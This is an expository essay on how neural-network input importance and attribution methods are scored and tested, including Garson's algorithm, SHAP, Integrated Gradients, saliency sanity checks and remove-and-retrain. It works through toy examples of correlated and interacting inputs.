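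With two hidden layers, the function a network computes no longer determines the score, even in principle. Suppose the first layer has one unit, A = relu(x), and the second has two, relu(A) and relu(−A), with output weights 1 and v. Since A is never negative, relu(−A) is always 0, and the network computes relu(x) whatever the value of v. But the sum of products along the paths from input to output is 1 − v, which could be any number. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* gives a similar reason to expect weight-product scores to do badly in deeper networks: an inactive unit's outgoing weights don't reflect its importance.

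Brett Wujek, another SAS employee in the forum, said the only real way to follow an input through the layers was a complicated application of the chain rule, which means calculating slopes. He suggested training a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions and taking the importance scores from the tree instead. This avoids the problem of equivalent weights, since the tree depends only on the predictions, but when two inputs carry the same information, which one the tree uses may still be arbitrary.

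### Two inputs with the same information

If the forecaster's two barometers always give identical readings, x_1 and x_2, and the best prediction is the reading itself, then the models x_1, ½x_1 + ½x_2 and 3x_1 − 2x_2 all make this prediction. The first model puts all the weight on the first barometer, the second splits it evenly, and the third gives the second barometer a negative weight. No amount of data from these two instruments can show which weights are right.

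Training can leave two identical inputs with different weights. If two inputs are equal in every training case, changing either of the weights that connect them to a given hidden unit has the same effect on the error. Ordinary backpropagation therefore shifts both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Adding weight decay shrinks the difference. This makes the ranking more stable, but only because the penalty is lower for two medium weights than for one large and one small.

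Methods that use the data differ in how they handle the overlap. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (Delicado and Peña, 2019) compares three ways to measure an input's relevance: omitting the input and fitting a new model, shuffling its values among the cases, or replacing it with a "ghost variable", the best prediction of that input from all the others.

In their formulas for a linear model, shuffling a standardised input with coefficient β gives it a relevance of 2β², however closely it is related to the other inputs. Omitting it or using its ghost gives β² times the share of its variance that the other inputs can't predict. Sand and mud at Lake Pareloup had a correlation of −0.98, so if they were the only two inputs, that share would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Shuffling would give mud the same relevance as if sand had never been measured, while using its ghost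 would give it about 4% of the relevance it would have if the two were independent.

Delicado and Peña object that shuffling ignores whether other inputs could replace the one being shuffled. They argue that an input is more relevant if nothing else can take its place. This is a good objection when deciding which measurements to keep. Shuffling comes closer to showing how the existing model responds to mud, although it creates samples that are nearly all sand and nearly all mud at once.

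They also look for groups of related inputs. For each input, they calculate how much the prediction for each case changes when the input's ghost replaces it, then examine how these changes vary together across inputs. This can find overlapping inputs without the analyst naming them in advance. With two identical barometers, however, each ghost equals the real reading, so both changes are always 0 and there is no variation to compare.

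*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can use the inputs differently. The barometers can illustrate the argument. One network relies more on the first barometer, and an equally good network relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one barometer above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both networks, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the networks.

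The preprint's proof has been checked with Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, but this doesn't show how often trained networks meet the condition. The simplest solution is to give up completeness and report the two barometers as tied. That would have prevented the mistake in the averaged ranking of the fifty imaginary networks, which put humidity first.

### A product of two inputs

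A score can also fail when the inputs carry entirely separate information. Suppose a network has perfectly learned y = x_1 x_2, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

When y = x_1x_2, the slope of y with respect to x_1 is x_2. Its average over the data is the average of x_2, which is 0, and the same holds with the inputs exchanged. Both inputs therefore have zero importance when measured by average slope, even though together they determine y exactly. If either one is removed, the best prediction of y from the other is 0 in every case, which is no better than having no inputs.

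A small ReLU network that imitates the product has the same problem with connection weights:

f(x) = relu(x_1 + x_2) + relu(−x_1 − x_2) − relu(x_1 − x_2) − relu(x_2 − x_1)

The network's output is positive when its two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Its magnitude is twice the smaller of the inputs' magnitudes. The connection weights method gives both inputs a score of exactly 0. Every version of Garson's algorithm gives each input 50%, which is sensible here.

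If the true relationship were y = x_1 x_2 + 0.1x_3, with a third independent input on the same scale, average slopes would rank x_3 first even though it accounts for only 1% of the variance in y. Forward stepwise selection would also choose x_3 first, because neither x_1 nor x_2 reduces the error alone. Backward removal would rank x_1 and x_2 above x_3, as would average squared slopes, which are 1 for each of them and 0.01 for x_3.

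The average slope fails here because it measures whether raising the input tends to raise the output, not how important the input is. Uncertain weights or correlated data can't explain the failure, since the function is known, the inputs are independent and every slope is correct.

### What an attribution shows about one case

Attribution methods avoid some of these problems by explaining one prediction at a time. Two of the best known are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Integrated Gradients averages the output's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the case in question. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others. Both depend on the function the network computes, not on how the weights represent it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that both methods can still fail at the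 tasks people use them for.

The result covers any method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the reference cases, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

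The toy fish network from the first section, which predicts the most fish at middling depths, shows the difficulty. Take shallow water, x = −3, as the baseline, and consider a spot at x = 1. The prediction there is 0.50 and the baseline prediction is almost 0, so by completeness depth, the only input, has an attribution of 0.50. A second network with the same curve shifted two units deeper has the same prediction and attribution at x = 1. But slightly deeper water lowers the first network's prediction and raises the second's, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which network they have.

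Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case, for example whether its output rises or falls as an input increases. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability p has specificity 1 − p and sensitivity p, which add up to 1. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

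The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input being studied must be able to vary continuously over an interval around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about. A baseline of zeros or a black image usually meets this condition. Second, the models must be flexible enough to combine a given behaviour near the case with many different piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

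The guarantee is also for the worst case. Training doesn't select for worst-case networks, so an attribution could be informative about most real networks even though it can't be trusted for all of them. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such methods can also fail on average, for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image data sets.

Their result matters because people read attributions this way. In a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to 0 to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That inference is not valid in general, nor is the similar one that a positive attribution means the output rises with the input.

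Bilodeau and colleagues find that the ordinary slope is often more reliable for questions about small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different values of the input. The forecaster who typed in a lower barometer reading was using the same approach.

### Importance across all good models

When many networks are equally good, one option is to study them all instead of choosing one. According to the online guide *Feature Importance*, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) proposed a measure called model reliance that works for any kind of model. A model's reliance on an input is its expected error after the input's values are shuffled, divided by its original error. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling does not change the expected error.

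They then define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. If the lowest value is well above 1, all of these models depend on the input, and if the highest is close to 1, none of them uses it much.

The identical barometers give an easy calculation. Let y be the barometer reading plus noise, with a variance of 1 for the reading and ¼ for the noise. Every model of the form ax_1 + (1 − a)x_2 has the lowest possible error, ¼. Shuffling the first barometer adds 2a² to the error, so the reliance on it is 1 + 8a²:

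| Model | Reliance on the first barometer | Reliance on both, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| x_2 | 1 | 9 |
| ½x_1 + ½x_2 | 3 | 9 |
| x_1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3x_1 − 2x_2 | 73 | 9 |

The first barometer's importance can be as low as 1 and has no upper limit unless the class restricts the coefficients. If negative coefficients aren't allowed, it ranges from 1 to 9. The data can't narrow these ranges further. Shuffling the two barometers together gives 9 for every model, so air pressure has a definite importance even though neither barometer does on its own.

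The range depends on the class of models and on the margin, which someone has to choose. For neural networks, the extremes are also hard to find. Fifty networks trained from random starting weights may all belong to the set, but training does not search for the networks that rely on an input most or least, so the spread of their scores probably understates the true range.

### Importance without a particular network

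Other statisticians define importance without referring to any trained network. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, follow Williamson and colleagues in defining it on the population, meaning all the cases from which the data are a sample. The importance of an input is

VI = (lowest possible error without the input) − (lowest possible error with all inputs)

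where the error is the expected squared difference between prediction and outcome. The formula contains no weights. A neural network serves only to estimate the two errors, so two networks with different weights are two estimates of the same quantity, and it makes sense to ask how far each one is off.

To avoid the computation of training a new network for each omitted input, Sun and Raskutti start from the existing weights, set the input to a constant, and continue training for a limited number of steps so that the other weights can adjust. They prove error bounds for sufficiently wide networks and show how to construct confidence intervals for the importance.

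Overlapping inputs remain a problem even with a precise definition. As Sun and Raskutti point out, VI approaches 0 when variables are correlated, and it is exactly 0 for each of the identical barometers. They mention Shapley values as an alternative. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution when inputs are added one at a time, starting from none, across all possible orders.

Shapley values share out the credit, but they can hide why it needs sharing. Suppose that y has a variance of 1 and contains no noise:

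| Relationship | VI of each input | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|
| y = x_1, and x_2 is an exact copy of x_1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| y = x_1 x_2, independent inputs | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

When the two inputs are copies, either can be dropped without losing accuracy, but in the product example dropping either one makes prediction impossible. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a hospital that used them to shorten its list of tests could not tell a duplicate test from an essential one. VI distinguishes the two cases, but it gives each copy a score of zero, so the hospital might drop both.

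### Significance tests for small networks

A more modest approach uses the weights only to test whether an input has any effect. In *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models*, McInerney and Burke (2023) test whether all the weights from one input to the hidden units could be 0. They estimate how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related, then combine the weights into a single statistic, as in a standard Wald test. Reordering the hidden units or flipping signs doesn't change the hypothesis, because weights that are all 0 remain 0.

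They tried the test on simulated data with six inputs, running each setting 1,000 times. A test at the 5% level should wrongly declare a useless input significant about 5% of the time. With two or four hidden units, the rate was between 3.5% and 5.7%. With six hidden units and five relevant inputs, it was between 3.5% and 6.4%. But with six hidden units and only three relevant inputs, it was 49% for 500 cases and 30% for 2,000, probably because some hidden units were nearly redundant and the data could not determine their weights.

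McInerney and Burke recommend a small weight-decay penalty, which they used in these simulations, and a hidden layer no larger than the number of inputs. The setting with the very high error rate met both recommendations, with six inputs and six hidden units. The error rate depended on the number of relevant inputs, and a researcher who already knew that number would have less need of the test.

They also applied the test to the medical expenses of 1,338 people with health insurance in the United States. A network with two hidden units had a typical error of about $4,600 on data left out of training, compared with $6,100 for linear regression. Body mass index, number of children and smoking were significant in networks with two, three, four and five hidden units. Age was significant with two, three and five hidden units but not with four, although linear regression had found a clear effect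 of age.

Even a reliable p-value doesn't rank the inputs. In the network with two hidden units, age, body mass index and smoking all had p-values below 0.001. To compare their effects, McInerney and Burke plotted how the average prediction changes when one input increases. Smoking added about $23,850 to a person's predicted expenses. Predicted expenses rose with body mass index only when the index was between about 20 and 35, and the effect of age was largest for young smokers.

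## Tests of attribution methods on deep networks

McInerney and Burke could plot the effect of smoking because the same input recorded it for every customer. The inputs of an image classifier have no such fixed meaning. The pixel at row 100, column 80 may show a bird's wing in one photograph and the sky in the next, so ranking the pixels over a whole data set would show little more than where photographers tend to put their subjects. In a language model, the twelfth word of one text may have nothing to do with the twelfth word of another. Researchers who study deep networks, which have many hidden layers, have therefore mostly asked which inputs mattered to individual predictions.

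### Why weight scores don't carry over

Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Suppose a simple convolutional network moves its weights across the image one pixel at a time and adds up the results. Every pixel away from the border reaches the output through the same weights, so Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method would score all these pixels equally, whatever the network had learned.

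Depth adds a second difficulty. In a network of ReLUs, the slope of the output for input i is

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_p a_p(x) W_p

Here p runs over the paths from input i to the output, and W_p is the product of the weights along a path. The factor a_p(x) is 1 if every unit on the path is active for this case, and 0 otherwise. The connection-weight method in effect sets every a_p to 1. In the small network f(x) = relu(relu(x_1) − 5 relu(x_2)), the path from x_1 has a product of 1. When x_2 is 0, raising x_1 from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. When x_2 is 1, the same change leaves the output at 0, because the last unit stays inactive until x_1 exceeds 5.

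Language models called transformers use the input words to calculate how strongly one word influences the processing of another, so some of the multipliers along a path depend on the input and aren't stored weights.

### Using weights to find interactions

One descendant of Garson's algorithm does work on networks with several hidden layers, but it detects interactions between inputs rather than ranking inputs by importance. Tsang, Cheng and Liu describe it in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. Two inputs interact if the function can't be written as a sum of two parts, one that doesn't depend on the first input and one that doesn't depend on the second. For example, x_1 and x_2 interact in x_1 x_2 but not in x_1² + x_2.

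Inputs can only interact if they meet at some hidden unit, so the method scores a pair of inputs i and k by adding up a term for each unit j in the first hidden layer:

ω(i, k) = Σ_j z_j × min(|w_ji|, |w_jk|)

The factor z_j is the path-product version of Garson's score, calculated for unit j instead of for an input. The score uses the minimum of the two input weights because a unit can't combine two inputs if it hardly receives one of them. If z_j is 2, input weights of 3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2, while weights of 1 and 1 give 2. With an average instead of the minimum, the first pair would score higher, at 3.1 against 2.

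Training matters too. Tsang and colleagues penalise the absolute sizes of the weights, which increases the training loss when the network keeps pairs of units that cancel each other. In one version they also add a small separate network for each input, so the main network doesn't have to represent effects that involve only one input.

They tested the method on ten known formulas with ten inputs each, using networks with four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, in which each input has 16.8 million paths to the output. They measured the probability that a pair of inputs that truly interact scores higher than a pair that doesn't. It averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a much slower method based on decision trees and 0.70 to 0.76 for three other statistical methods. On real data about Californian house prices, the method ranked longitude and latitude as the strongest interacting pair.

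The version with separate networks scored only 0.70 on one formula, while the plain version scored 0.98. This happened because the separate networks could approximate the formula's term √(x_8² + x_9² + x_10²) with three independent curves, so the interaction largely disappeared from the weights being scored. As with the earlier ranking methods, the result depends on which parts of the network happen to learn which parts of the formula. The method also relies on each column of the table meaning the same thing in every row, as longitude does, and the pixels of a photograph have no such fixed meaning.

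### Dividing up one prediction

The simplest attribution for a single case is the slope at that case:

G_i(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

For an image classifier, f is the score for one class, such as "bird". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) displayed the slope of f with respect to each pixel as a picture, now called a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. This is the partial-derivative method from the 1990s, applied to one image instead of summarized over many cases.

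A slope can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, so the slope at x = 2 is 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by averaging the slopes all the way from the baseline x′:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

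In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs get the same attributions, even if their weights differ. Garson's algorithm fails this requirement, and so do two attribution methods designed for deep networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients meets it, but its attributions depend on the choice of baseline. The usual baseline is a black image, which makes the factor x_i − x′_i equal to 0 for every black pixel. The black feathers of a crow therefore get no attribution, even if the network uses them to recognise crows.

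Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among the members of a team. Let N be the set of n inputs, and let v(S) be the network's output when only the inputs in S are known. The attribution to input i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, and with two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its inputs, min(x_1, x_2), with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3, and inputs not yet added are set to 0. If x_1 is added first, it contributes nothing, since min(1, 0) = 0, and adding x_2 then raises the output to 1. In the other order, x_2 contributes nothing and x_1 contributes 1, so each input gets an average of ½. Integrated Gradients gives x_1 all the credit, because x_1 is the smaller input along the line the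 method follows from (0, 0) to (1, 3).

| Baseline | Neither known | Only x_1 | Only x_2 | Both | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero-baseline case and say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The second row shows that changing the baseline for x_2 alone can change the Shapley values.

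Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, including that they add up to the prediction and that an input's attribution never falls if its contribution to the model rises. But the proof takes as given v, the network's output for each subset of inputs, so someone still has to decide what the network would output without an input.

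Suppose a network copies the first of the two identical barometers and never uses the second, and today both read 10 units above average. Lundberg and Lee define v as the expected output given the known inputs. Either reading is enough to predict the output, so each barometer gets an attribution of 5. Practical estimates often assume that the inputs are independent. Under that assumption, the second reading gives no information about the first, and the attributions are 10 and 0. The equal attributions describe what the readings reveal about the output, while 10 and 0 describe which input changes it. Software may label both results "SHAP".

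Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what users can infer from Integrated Gradients and SHAP in the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out how the methods behave on ordinary trained networks.

### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector can outline a bird in a photo without using a neural network, so a saliency map that outlines the bird may not explain why a network answered "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, at a time when people often judged the maps by eye. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce a different map once the weights are random.

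"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, using a large classifier of photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way.

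In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions changed, and the correlation with the original signed map fell to about zero almost at once. The bird probably remained visible because the method multiplies an average slope by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. For the same reason, a white digit on a black background appears in the map whatever the weights are.

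In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the false labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. The Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digits clearly, and an analyst could have mistaken them for sound explanations.

A method that fails the test can't help much with debugging, but passing proves little, since even a map of random noise calculated from the weights would change when they are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questions the failures, arguing that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, most methods will highlight it whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore put two objects in each image and trained networks to label only one. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation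 both picked out the relevant object, and both gave different maps for a random network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to the order in which the test randomizes layers. Because it starts at the output, the lower layers stay trained for most of the test, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. This can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even after every layer was randomized. The two-object experiment shows that the method can respond to training, but for ordinary photographs its maps remain poor evidence of what a network has learned.

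### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. But the classifier may get worse only because it was never trained on images missing so many pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by deleting 90% of the pixels at random. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so they still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

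Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, follows from this result:

1. Calculate the attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on the altered images and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with deleting pixels at random.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than random deletion does. These are the results for ImageNet:

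| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Slope | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using slopes | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, using slopes | 39.23% | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. The two successful methods add random noise to an image 15 times and calculate the slopes each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared slopes, and VarGrad takes their variance. The basic methods did badly partly because they ranked pixels with large negative attributions last. Squaring the attributions made these methods slightly better than random. The remaining difference may be because the basic methods removed scattered pixels, whose neighbours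 carry much of the same information, while VarGrad tended to remove whole objects.

A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong about the original network, because ROAR measures how well a retrained network does without the removed inputs. If two barometers give identical readings, the original network may rely entirely on one, but a retrained network can use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant inputs can delay the fall in accuracy.

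The test also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, accuracy held up until 70% were gone. The paper's own method did better, and smoothing its maps raised its score to match the best methods. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so at least part of the score depends on the shape of the removed regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and a related measure, ROAD. VarGrad's lead over random deletion is too large to dismiss, but small differences in ROAR scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

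### Shuffling correlated inputs

Unfamiliar cases cause trouble in tabular data too. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examined the common practice of scoring a trained model's inputs by shuffling their values. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who led the work on ROAR. A 2021 version adds Zhou as an author.) If a medical model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men, unlike those the model was trained on.

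One test used data generated from a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first five had coefficients of 1, and x_9 had a coefficient of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, linear regression, random forests (collections of decision trees) and networks with 20 hidden units all ranked the inputs correctly. When x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above the other inputs with coefficients of 1, and frequently above x_9. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly.

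The regression shows that correlation alone doesn't cause the error. Shuffling x_1 pairs high values of x_1 with low values of x_2, and the training data contain almost no such cases. A straight line extends sensibly into these empty regions, but a flexible model can predict almost anything there. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar data, the networks' predictions disagreed much more in the empty regions than near the data. The importance scores then include each network's arbitrary behaviour there. Kemp and colleagues' randomization method had worked on correlated data, but this experiment shows that such methods won't always do so.

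Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing an input's replacement values from its distribution given the other inputs, or retraining the model after removing or shuffling the input. In their simulation, these alternatives agreed, and all gave x_1 and x_2 less importance as the two became more correlated. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they only shuffled it and low when they also retrained the model, probably because the season and other inputs carry similar information.

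Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also call free shuffling flawed and propose restricted versions that reduce or remove the unrealistic cases. These include a conditional form of model reliance, the shuffling measure described in the previous section. Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers, had helped to introduce the original measure.

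### Recent tests, mostly on language models

Researchers usually test attributions on text by deleting words. They rarely retrain the model afterwards, because retraining a large language model for every attribution method would cost too much. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's probability for its answer when the top-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency, the fall when only those words remain. If a model is 90% sure that a review is positive, 40% sure without the top words and 85% sure with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

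Three recent papers test particular attribution methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the weight-randomization test on a new image classifier designed to be interpretable. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines attributions from existing methods into graphs and deletes text from the prompts of two fairly small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 features, meaning properties that a language model represents internally, and compares the scores with what happens when researchers alter each feature.

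| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing the weights | The image classifier's own saliency maps | Pass: the maps change considerably |
| Deleting text from prompts | Graphs built from five attribution methods | Better than the plain attributions in 40 of 40 tests, by 11% on average |
| Altering features: size of the effect | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Weak pass: correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 |
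| Altering features: direction of the effect | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Fail: no reliable correlation |
| Altering features: direction of the effect | Weights of a linear classifier | Pass: correlation of 0.41 |

The 40 wins are less varied than they sound, since they come from five methods, two models, two data sets and two measures. They also show only that the graphs improve on plain attributions, which could themselves be poor.

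In the test with altered features, plain weights predicted the direction of an effect better than SHAP did. The classifier was linear, so each weight had the same meaning in every case. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP attribution is w_i(x_i − average of x_i). Its sign depends on whether the input is above or below average, and it averages to zero over the whole data set, which may be why the attributions carried so little information about direction. Even for the size of an effect, a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

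Deletion tests have problems specific to text. One is that a language model can supply the deleted information from memory. If the sentence giving a famous person's birthplace is deleted, the model may still write the correct town, and the test would wrongly count that sentence as unimportant. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this recall limited the comprehensiveness results of every method it compared on short biographies.

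The scale of the scores can matter as much as their order. Some tests blur words instead of deleting them, and keep more of a word if its score is higher. Such a test keeps about four times as much of the text for a method whose scores average 0.8 as for one whose scores average 0.2, so the first method can appear better at finding sufficient evidence even if it ranks the words no better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by keeping the same expected amount of text for every method. With that correction, some methods pick out a few words that are enough for the answer, some find evidence spread widely through the text, and others give nearly everything a high score, so the best method depends on what the user wants.

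Developers can also choose a test that their method is guaranteed to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations check whether attributions add up to the change in the output. Integrated Gradients passes this check by construction, but so would a method that attributed the entire change to the first word of every sentence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the model as well as the test. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of specified changes to the input and the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Slopes fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and deletion usually fails the second. A model trained throughout on texts with missing words could meet the second condition without being retrained for each test. This would deal with the problem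 behind both ROAR and the criticism of shuffling, but only for developers who can choose how to train the model.

### Using attributions to find faults

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or the side effects of altering the data, so they derived their method, Integrated Gradients, from stated requirements instead. They applied it to image, text and chemistry networks and reported that it helped with debugging and extracting rules.

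One picture shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, with some of the attribution on the leaf. A test that scores maps by how well they stay inside the butterfly's outline would give this map a lower score. But the network may be using the leaf, and its developer would want to know, because the network might then miss a butterfly on a brick wall. The developer can check by replacing the leaf in the photograph and running the network again.

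An attribution used this way only has to be better than guessing at finding inputs worth testing, even if it is wrong about some pixels, because the developer then tests those inputs by editing the photograph. If the map highlights the wrong input, the developer wastes a few minutes. A map that shows nothing suspicious is more dangerous, because an input with an attribution near zero can still affect the output. A developer who stops looking because the leaf is dark on the map could release a network that depends on the leaf.

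## What it means to call a network opaque

A ranking can be accurate and still leave a network largely unexplained. Suppose a small network, much simpler than Baxt's, predicts whether a patient is having a heart attack. Its four inputs are an abnormal electrocardiogram (e), typical chest pain (p), older age (a) and sweating (s), each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. An analyst switches each input in turn while holding the others fixed, and records the average size of the change in the output. As shares of the total, the importances are 40% for e, 30% for p, 20% for a and 10% for s. This method doesn't use the weights, so the faults of Garson's algorithm don't affect it.

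At least two networks would produce exactly this ranking:

- **Additive network:** f = 4e + 3p + 2a + s
- **Interacting network:** f = 4e + 3p + 2ae + s

This example assumes that half the patients have each finding and that the findings are independent. Switching the electrocardiogram between normal and abnormal changes the additive network's output by 8 for everyone. It changes the interacting network's output by 12 for older patients and by 4 for younger ones, which also averages 8. The other three findings produce average changes of 6, 4 and 2 in both networks, so both networks have the same ranking. But if the electrocardiogram is normal, being older raises the additive network's output and lowers the interacting network's. A physician who has only the ranking can't tell which network the hospital uses.

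### Reproducing behaviour without explaining it

Psychologists ran into a similar problem when they used neural networks, which they called connectionist models, to study the mind. McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that such networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories.

Suppose a network learns to diagnose heart attacks and makes the same mistakes as cardiologists. Its designer chose the layers and the training cases, but training determined the weights, so the designer may have no idea why either the network or the doctors make these mistakes. The network could still help someone find a theory that explains them, partly because it is easier to experiment on than a cardiologist.

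Defenders of connectionism replied that the critics wanted the wrong kind of theory. Goldsmith (1998) credits Seidenberg with perhaps the most explicit reply, which borrows Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory systematically sets out what experiments have found, and on this view the critics were faulting networks for not doing so. Even if that is right, someone still has to show that a particular network explains something. The ranking of the four findings is purely descriptive because it summarises how the output responds but doesn't explain why age matters to the network or to the heart.

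### Rules in place of ranks

Some computer scientists in the 1990s tried to extract if-then rules from trained networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these techniques in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain their results.

Rules can distinguish the two heart-attack networks. Suppose the hospital admits a patient whenever the output is 0 or more. The rule "if the electrocardiogram is normal, the pain is typical and the patient is older, admit" then holds for the additive network, whose output for such patients is 0 or 2, but not for the interacting network, whose output is −4 or −2.

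An analyst can sometimes prove a rule without checking every kind of patient. If the electrocardiogram is abnormal and the pain is typical, those two findings contribute 7 to either output. Age and sweating can subtract at most 3, so the output is at least 4 and the hospital always admits the patient. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun obtained if-then rules with validity interval analysis, which also works with ranges of values instead of single cases.

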